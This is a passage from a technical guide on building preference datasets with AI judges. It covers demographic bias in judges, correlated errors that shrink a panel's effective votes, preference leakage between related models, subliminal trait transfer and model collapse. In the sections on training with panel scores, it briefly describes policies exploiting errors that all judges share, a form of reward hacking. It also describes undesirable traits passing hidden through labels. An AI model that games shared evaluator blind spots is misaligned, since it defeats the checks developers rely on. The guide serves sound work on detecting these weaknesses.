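Small differences can still add up to a consistent lean, and comparing individual labels may miss part of it. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared the whole spread of ratings instead. If $p$ is the model's distribution over a five-point scale and $q$ is a group's, their similarity is

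$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j\le k}(p_j - q_j)\Big|$$

The sum measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In one of the paper's examples, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the similarity of their ratings is only 0.75.

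Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models. All 12 that had been tuned to follow instructions were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap in similarity scores between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. Each text had only about six ratings, so a small group's distribution is very rough, which can lower its similarity score. When the researchers used the same number of annotators from each group, the gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for the tuned models.

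Brown and colleagues also used two of the datasets in this study, and on those datasets both teams found that models' labels were closer to white annotators' labels. The teams disagree mostly about whether the gap is large enough to matter. It rarely matters for a single label, but a consistent lean across all 50,000 labels is a label bias.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked the same question about reward models, using 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Elle used a reward model to score each possible answer, turned the scores into probabilities and compared the result with the answers of 60 groups of people. Seven reward models differed widely in how closely they matched people overall. This match is hard to interpret, because a model whose scores are further apart will produce a more lopsided distribution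 than another model, even if both rank the answers identically.

The order of the groups was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models. Overall, the models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Occhipinti and colleagues found that judges were closest to people with a college degree, so no single group is always favoured. These reward models are also several years old. The developers would have to run the comparison on their own reward model, with questions that resemble what their users ask.

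Telling a model whom to represent does not reliably help. Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models away from these biases. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned judges to answer as a Black annotator, the similarity between the judges' ratings and Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Black annotators did rate comments as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction exaggerated this real difference by raising the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost exactly average, yet telling the judges to answer as a woman still raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Developers who want labels that represent a group need people from that group, with extra sampling if the group is small. They can then run a test such as the group-wise AltRA-Test.

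Assigned identities can cause even larger changes outside English. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla comments for hate speech while changing the identity in the instructions, for instance from "female" to "not female". The identity was assigned to the AI annotator rather than the comment's author, so the experiment tests how easily a persona affects a model's labels. The share of labels that changed ranged from less than 1% to 31%, depending on the model and the identity. Repeating the same instructions would have shown how much of this was random.

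Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed 21% of its labels when the identity changed between "female" and "not female", while Qwen 2.5 7B changed 0.9%. But consistency is of little use if the labels are inaccurate. Llama 3.2 3B changed only 0.6% of its labels, yet with the "female" identity its kappa with the human labels was 0.04, barely better than chance, compared with 0.69 for Qwen.

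The Bangla experiment does not show whether judges treat Bangla text worse than English text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) describes a direct test, designed for English and Chinese, in which the judge compares the best answer with a translation of it. The judge should usually call a tie because the content is the same. For a dataset that includes Bangla, bilingual readers would first have to confirm that each translation is as good as the original, because a judge should prefer the original to a clumsy translation.

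## Measuring how often AI judges make the same mistakes

Developers often add a second judge to catch the first one's errors. They keep the labels on which the two agree and send the rest to people for review. This works only if the judges make mistakes on different pairs. If both pick the longer answer whenever the choice is close, they will agree on wrong labels, and nobody will review those pairs.

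### How often two judges are wrong together

Take a set of false claims, and suppose one judge accepts a share $p_1$ of them and another accepts a share $p_2$. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first judge accepts a false claim and 0 when it doesn't, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the other judge. The share of false claims that both accept is the average of $E_1E_2$. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the shared rate is $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance. The covariance, in turn, is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, which gives

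$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this rate "false agreement". If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept $0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.09$, or 4.6%. The second judge then disagrees with 54% of the first judge's errors, instead of 90%. In the worst case, the judges make all the same errors and the second judge exposes none of the first's.

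The formula also works for preference pairs, because each pair has only two answers, so two judges that both choose wrongly have given the same label. Suppose the developers of the invented dataset add a second judge, and each judge mislabels 15% of the 50,000 pairs.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the judges agree | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| Wrong labels among those pairs | 1,125 | 3,675 |
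| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 3.0% | 8.7% |

The judges with correlated errors agree more often, so they look more trustworthy, but their agreed labels are wrong nearly three times as often.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

The same reasoning extends to larger panels. If the errors of $k$ judges have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation $\bar\rho$, the average of those errors has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,(1+(k-1)\bar\rho)$. The average of $n$ independent errors would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

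$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

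$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes was right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as weighting each judge by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap on any of Kohli's four datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the correlation between the judges' errors, to 0.456.

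Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge marked wrong may have chosen a reading that a minority of people share. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Adding judges doesn't seem to help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on three tasks from the same collection and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

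A panel of judges can be useful even if it is worth only about two independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to validate labels for shopping data. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every one of them. Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on three of the four datasets, probably because a majority vote counts weak and strong judges equally. Identifying the best member requires trusted labels, so a developer who has none may reasonably prefer a panel to guessing which judge is best.

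Another weakness of the effective number of votes is that it depends only on how judges err two at a time. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10 of 100 pairs, and any two of them are both wrong on 4. If all three mislabel the same 4 pairs, the majority is wrong on 4. If all three never mislabel the same pair, each two judges are wrong together on a different 4, and the majority is wrong on 12, which is worse than using one judge. The formula gives 1.8 effective votes in both cases.

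Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all members of a panel fail together. Chen also tested 67 models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open ones, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The size of that gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number. But voting can't give the right answer when every member is wrong, so developers should count those cases directly as well as calculating correlations.

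### Why better models may not fix this

Better judges make fewer errors, which lowers $p_1$ and $p_2$, but the errors that remain tend to be more alike.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, which means that two strong models from rival developers tended to share more wrong answers than two weak ones.

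Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. It subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, much as Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models count as similar if they only slightly prefer different options. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

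Faulty answer keys might explain some of this trend. If a question's official answer is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's errors as it improves. Neither study shows whether the trend has continued to the models of late 2026. Models do still make the same mistakes, since Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 among 15 models from mid-2026 on a mixture of benchmarks.

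### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that, unlike these measurements, doesn't require knowing the right answers. The developers write claims in opposing pairs, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, so that exactly one claim in each pair is true. They show each claim separately to both judges and count the pairs in which both judges accept both claims. In each of those pairs, the judges have accepted the same false claim, so the count is a minimum for the number of errors they share.

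In an example from the paper, two judges see 100 opposing pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the check certifies a shared error rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%. The check misses the other 4 because both judges reject the true claim, which makes their answers consistent and indistinguishable from correct ones.

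Disagreement between judges reveals only the part of their errors that they don't share, so no analysis of the same verdicts can find the missing 4. If the true claims in those pairs were false and the false ones true, the judges would be right, but the recorded verdicts would be the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the equivalent for numerical scores. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give an answer that is two points better.

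Gorbett and colleagues tested the check on 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. It certified 71–98% of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. This range makes the check look better than it is, because the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. Adjusting the threshold for a "yes" to remove most of this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. On three of the four datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but the check could prove only that at least 2–11% were. The check is weakest for judges that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones developers would most like to use, because those judges can still be wrong. It also relies on the claims in each pair being opposites. If both claims are true, two judges that accept both have made no mistake.

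For preference labels, the nearest equivalent is to swap the answers. "The first answer is better" is true in one order and false in the other, unless the answers are equally good. The developers of the invented dataset already have their judge's verdicts on 2,000 pairs in both orders, so they run the second judge on the same pairs. Suppose that both judges choose whichever answer comes first on 60 pairs, and whichever comes second on 20. If none of these 80 pairs are ties, the judges share an error in one of the two orders on each of them, or on 4% of all pairs. This shows that the judges share a position bias. The check can't detect a shared preference for longer answers, however, because judges who choose the longer answer in both orders are consistent.

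### Mixing model families

The usual advice is to choose judges from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but had little effect on how often both accepted the same false claim. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, while the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

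The formula explains why. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared rate only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the $p_1p_2$ term contributes 4 points whatever the correlation is. If the judge from the other family accepts 26% of false claims, the shared rate returns to 9.8%. Something like this happened in the experiment, where two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, pairing judges from different families lowered the shared rate by about a point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. The shared rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models matter far more than whether they come from the same family.

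Kohli's results for written verdicts are similar to the probe results. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that mixing families did not make the judges independent when they all used the same prompt. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A judge from another family is therefore a sensible candidate, but the developers still have to measure its errors.

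### When no fact settles the matter

The results are similar for preference pairs in which one answer is objectively better. Kohli ran the nine judges on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, whose labels are fixed in advance, and found a correlation of 0.44 and 1.99 effective votes. The majority was right on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. For coding and factual questions, developers should therefore expect panels of AI judges to provide about two effective votes.

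For personal advice, an "error" can only mean a disagreement with what people chose. This makes correlations hard to interpret, because when a human label is wrong, all the judges that chose correctly appear to share a mistake. Suppose two judges are each right 85% of the time and the human majority is right 90% of the time, all independently. Both judges will disagree with the majority on 9.3% of pairs, mostly because the majority is wrong. Measured against the human labels, their errors will have a correlation of 0.26, when the true correlation is zero. A true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.55. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the reference has this effect on scores in general, and suggest using two references with unrelated errors to remove it. Reference labels that share the judges' errors have the opposite effect and hide them.

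This casts some doubt on the high correlations reported for subjective tasks. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the amounts by which the two models' ratings differed from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation must come from peculiarities in the human ratings.

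Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, provide better evidence because they accounted for how judges rated similar items. They compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and dialogues on scales that people had also used. On all seven of these datasets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. The researchers then examined the 84 ratings where Jev differed from people with the most confidence. The language models gave the same "wrong" rating 96.0% of the time. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that rating to other items with the same criterion and human label.

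So a judge with a very different design still made much the same errors. But most of those confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed, and the judges may not have known the conventions the raters followed. For example, people gave essays one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the language models almost never did. If missing instructions caused that gap, clearer instructions or a few rated examples might remove it, but adding more judges would not.

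For contested questions, it may be better to check whether a panel reproduces the spread of human opinion. Li and colleagues compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share among many people (100 per item on most tasks), and calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. The 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people on the language tasks, and a different panel of 32 was equivalent to 1.5 people on a task about toxic comments. If the figure for advice were also 1.5, the three human labels on each advice pair in the invented reference sample could reflect the range of opinion better than 32 AI judges would, but nobody has measured this for advice.

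### Choosing and using a panel

The practical rule is to choose judges that share few errors on pairs with trustworthy answers, and never to treat their agreement as proof that a label is correct. The developers of the invented dataset can start with 300 coding pairs whose programs they can run to check the answers. Their current judge mislabels 45 of these pairs, and they compare two candidates for a second judge.

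| | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it mislabels | 45 | 54 |
| Pairs that it and the judge both mislabel | 22 | 14 |
| The judge's errors that it exposes | 23 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Pairs on which it and the judge disagree | 46 | 71 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 8.7% | 6.1% |

Candidate D is less accurate than C but is the better check. It also costs more to use. If the whole dataset resembles the coding pairs, people would have to review about 11,800 disagreements with D, compared with 7,700 with C, at a dollar or more per label. Because the counts in this test are small, the developers should confirm D's advantage on new pairs. They should also repeat the test on writing and advice, as far as they can find trustworthy labels.

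The same principle applies to larger panels. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that made less similar errors. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points on all four datasets, although the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the real gains are probably smaller. In Kohli's data, five judges provided 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes, so a panel of more than five is seldom worth paying for. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that the mix of model families can also change which answer wins a pairwise comparison. This matters most when a judge is related to a model that wrote the answers or will train on the labels, because that relationship can cause preference leakage.

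However the developers choose the panel, they should have people label a random sample of the pairs on which all its members agree, because checking only the disagreements cannot uncover an error that every member makes. They can start with the 68 pairs in the reference sample where all three people rejected the first judge's choice. If the second judge's errors were independent of the first's, it would repeat the first judge's verdict on only about 10 of these pairs. If it repeats 30 or more, the developers should read those pairs to see what the two judges have in common, or whether the three people were wrong.

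For factual questions, giving AI judges evidence helps more than adding judges. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models true claims and false claims made by changing a number or a name. They limited the main comparison to changes that GPT-4o could detect. For 15.9% of the claims with a changed number, all three judges accepted the claim, three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names the rate was only 3.1%, but that was 18 times the expected rate. When the judges saw a trusted reference passage, they never all accepted the same false claim.

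That is a best case, because the passage directly contradicted each altered claim. Zhou and Lin also rechecked every scientific claim that a majority had accepted, using a simple keyword search to find evidence. Using the three best-matching sentences cut the share of false claims accepted from 21% to 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 60% to 33%. The equivalent for a preference dataset is to give the judge a source, a worked solution or the result of running the code, and to set aside pairs for which no good evidence turns up.

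Shared errors do more harm once a policy trains on the labels, because training pushes the policy toward answers that score well, even by mistake. Afrin and Shihab study a simple case in which a system generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel. If each judge's error has variance 1, the average error has variance $v = 1/n_{\text{eff}}$, and under their assumptions the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any offset that applies to every answer to the prompt. With nine judges and 1,000 answers, the limit is 1.2 if the judges' errors are independent and 2.5 if the correlation is 0.4. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already shown that when several reward models were averaged, the policy exploited their errors less but still found answers that all of them wrongly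 scored highly.

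## Detecting circularity between the models that write, label and grade

Judges from different companies can share errors, but related models carry a more specific risk. If one model's habits shape the answers and a related model labels or grades them, it can reward those habits as if they were signs of quality. When every available judge belongs to the same family, the verdicts alone won't reveal this, so the developers need to know which models wrote, labeled and graded the data.

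### Drawing a lineage record

A lineage record lists the model and version that wrote each prompt, answer and label, and what each model learned from. The record for the invented dataset might look like this, where X and Y are two model families.

| Role | Model | Known origins | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | X-2 | Unknown | 50,000 prompts |
| Model A | X-3 Small | Trained on answers from X-3 | 50,000 answers |
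| Model B | Y-1, the developers' current chatbot | Pretrained model Y and human-written examples | 50,000 answers |
| Judge | X-3 | Unknown | 50,000 labels |
| Policy | Y-2 | Starts from Y-1 | None yet |
| Final grader | X-3 | Unknown | Win rates for the policy |

The exact version matters because a provider may update a model without changing its name. If a provider doesn't disclose its training data, the developers should write "unknown", since an empty cell is easy to read as "none".

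Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, use a diagram that suits this purpose. Each model or data source is a point, and an arrow runs from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Natural data has no incoming arrows. A preference dataset also needs arrows from each judge to the models that its verdicts train or grade. With those added, three links in the invented dataset look risky:

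1. The judge, X-3, taught model A, so it may favour A's answers because they resemble its own.
2. X-3 labels the training pairs and also grades the finished policy, so the policy gets credit for learning X-3's mistakes.
3. Model B is an earlier version of the policy, so the policy trains partly on its predecessor's answers.

Some arrows may not have been recorded. For instance, a labeller who asks a chatbot for its opinion creates an arrow from that chatbot to the human labels.

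### How much a related judge inflates a score

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured what happens when a judge is related to the model that generated the training data. They call a model trained on a generator's output its student, and distinguish three kinds of relatedness between generator and judge:

- **Same model.** One model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two started as a copy of the other, or trained on its output.
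- **Same family.** The two are versions or sizes of one product line, which usually share a design and much of their training data.

They took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer each one. They then fine-tuned the same small model separately on each set of answers, producing three students that differed only in their teacher. They did this once with Mistral 7B and once with Qwen 2.5 14B, starting from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other companies' models. The three teachers then compared the students' answers two at a time, on 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

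Write $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)+\mathrm{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate, and the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and the student's own judge exceeds it by 10 points, which is a fifth of the average. The same holds for the other student, so the score is 20%. The average of two judges isn't a measure of true quality, so this score doesn't mean that a fifth of the wins were undeserved.

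In a real case from AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The two relative excesses are 19.9% for GPT-4o and 16.9% for Gemini, which average to 18.4%. These are the scores averaged over both benchmarks:

| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
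| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama are harder to interpret than the high ones. They may mean that neither judge favoured its student, but the scores would also be near zero if the two judges had similar preferences, even if both overrated the same student.

Leakage weakened as the models became less closely related, but slowly. In the inheritance test, Mistral students wrote the training answers for a second generation of Mistral students. The leakage score with the original judges was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the second generation used different prompts. When the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the generators, the score was 8.9%. It fell to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All of these models are now old, and nobody knows how far the figures apply to current model families.

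Mixing either human-written text or answers from a range of other models into the training data reduces leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues cut the generator's share of the data to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Leakage fell with the share, but they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

In the experiment closest to the invented dataset, GPT-4o or Gemini labelled answers instead of writing them. Student models first learned from human-written examples and then trained with DPO on the labelled pairs. Their leakage score was 5.2%, against 23.6% for students that trained directly on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers. Labels alone therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than text does. This is only partly reassuring for the developers, because X-3's student also wrote half of the answers in their dataset. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming,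 so they should look for it first where no fact settles which answer is better.

### Self-preference and real quality

A judge shows self-preference when it overrates its own text more than other people's. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and from nine teaching assistants on 90 programming students' answers. Three researchers rated the model's feedback higher on average than the assistants', but the model rated its own feedback even higher than the researchers did. So a model can be better than its rivals and still overrate itself. Some of the excess could be leniency, since a lenient judge would overrate the assistants' feedback too.

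Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is a poor test for preference leakage, which concerns text that the judge didn't write and that judges seem unable to recognise. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the three judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, around or below chance. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers evidently contained distinctive features that the students had learned from their teachers.

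Another experiment indicates that those habits are partly matters of style and formatting. When a separate model rewrote the students' answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had nearly the same effect. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, so much of the leakage for that pair had some other source.

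A student that is really better should get a high win rate from both judges. If both give it 60%, each win rate equals the average and the leakage score is zero. The score can still mislead if one judge is more accurate than the other. For example, if Gemini's student writes more correct code and only Gemini detects this, the score would be high even though neither judge is biased. Human labels, or running the code, can show whether the high score comes from bias or from a more accurate judge.

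The developers already have enough human labels for a first test. Li, Sun and colleagues also define an "error bias", which compares a judge's two kinds of mistake. In the reference sample, the human majority preferred model B in 258 pairs, and the judge wrongly chose its own student, A, in 90 of them (35%). The majority preferred A in 342 pairs, and the judge wrongly chose B in 42 (12%). The error bias is

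$$\frac{90}{258} - \frac{42}{342} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 points in favour of A. Human mistakes would account for about 5 of those points if the majority is right 90% of the time, because A wins more often and more of the human verdicts for B are therefore wrong. The rest could come from the family connection or from the judge's taste for length, which A's answers satisfy.

The developers can separate these explanations by having a model from neither family rewrite both answers in a neutral style at equal length, checking that the content survives, and running the judge again. They should also have an unrelated judge of similar ability label the 600 original pairs. If that judge has a much smaller error bias, the relationship becomes the more likely explanation. Telling the judge to be impartial is unlikely to help. In a test on human-labelled comparisons that included answers from GPT-4's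 student models, warning GPT-4 barely changed its error bias (18.3 with the warning, 17.8 without).

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some influences are invisible to anyone who reads the dataset. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student often acquired the trait even though the data never mentioned it. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher, whatever the data.

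Follow-up work disputes how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and found that it disappeared when all the weights were trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect reliably only with LoRA, but treats that as a clue to how the effect works. The effect may not require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as they do in most preference datasets.

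Labels can also pass a judge model's traits to a student model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote all the answers and a biased judge only chose between them. The student's preferences still moved towards the judge's, in some cases more strongly after a second round. The results varied between traits. The main experiments didn't use ordinary written verdicts, and the evidence for those is only preliminary.

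Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when students learned from their own outputs and a judge's numerical scores. The judge's trait reached the student in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small. Kim and Choi describe, for example, a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, which is much less than a 7-point change in how often the student picks one. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. Undesirable traits, such as a preference for rude answers, could also reach the student.

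A trait can also survive several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models. Each model was a fresh copy of the same base, trained only on number sequences written by the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which started from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so they aren't estimates for a typical chain.

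When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed a trace of the trait. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that would appear under different instructions.

Recording the base model of every judge and generator is a useful precaution for the developers. X-3 and the policy come from different families, which makes hidden transfer through the labels less likely. Model B and the policy share a base, so B's answers deserve more suspicion, even if they look harmless. The experiments used unusually simple traits and data, and nobody has shown how much hidden transfer matters in an ordinary preference dataset.

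### When each model trains on the last one's output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about repeated rounds. It describes model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare material and later produce text that has little in common with the original data. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly used each model to generate a replacement dataset for training the next. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

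Rare kinds of request disappear partly by chance. If a kind of request makes up a share $q$ of a model's output, a new dataset of $M$ examples contains none of it with probability $(1-q)^M$. For a kind of request that appears on average once in 50,000 prompts, this probability is 37% in a single round the size of the invented dataset. Once it has disappeared, later models have no examples from which to recover it.

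The experiment replaced the data in every round, which real developers seldom do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, if some standard statistical assumptions hold and each round has enough samples. It also constructs cases without those assumptions in which collapse is very fast. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), still describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and calls an adequate share of real data critical.

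Part of the disagreement about model collapse comes from conflicting definitions, which *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) finds across papers and sometimes within a single paper. Losing rare dialects is a very different failure from producing nonsense, and a dataset can lose dialects without any sign of nonsense.

Wu and colleagues extend the question to several models that learn from each other. They call a source stable if it doesn't update, and prove for some standard statistical models that whether a model collapses depends on whether every source it learns from can be traced back to a stable one. In one of their examples, a model trains only on its own output, and a second model learns from the first and from stable data. Both collapse, despite the stable data given to the second.

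In the invented dataset, models A and B write the answers and are stable as long as they stay frozen. If the developers replace both with later versions of the policy and discard the earlier data, the policy will train only on its own answers. Keeping the first 50,000 pairs would prevent that, but this original data is also AI-written, so keeping it would preserve its narrow topics and its judge's bias toward longer answers.

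### Why judge scores rise in every round

Theories of collapse usually assume that a model imitates all of the earlier output. Preference training selects from it, and Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the consequences. In each round, a model generates $K$ candidates, the Bradley-Terry rule picks one according to a score $r$, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. With many candidates, the chance of producing answer $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

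$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as ordinary reward training with a drift penalty of strength $\tau = 1/t$, so each round weakens the effective penalty even if nobody changes a setting.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that for any $K$ of two or more,

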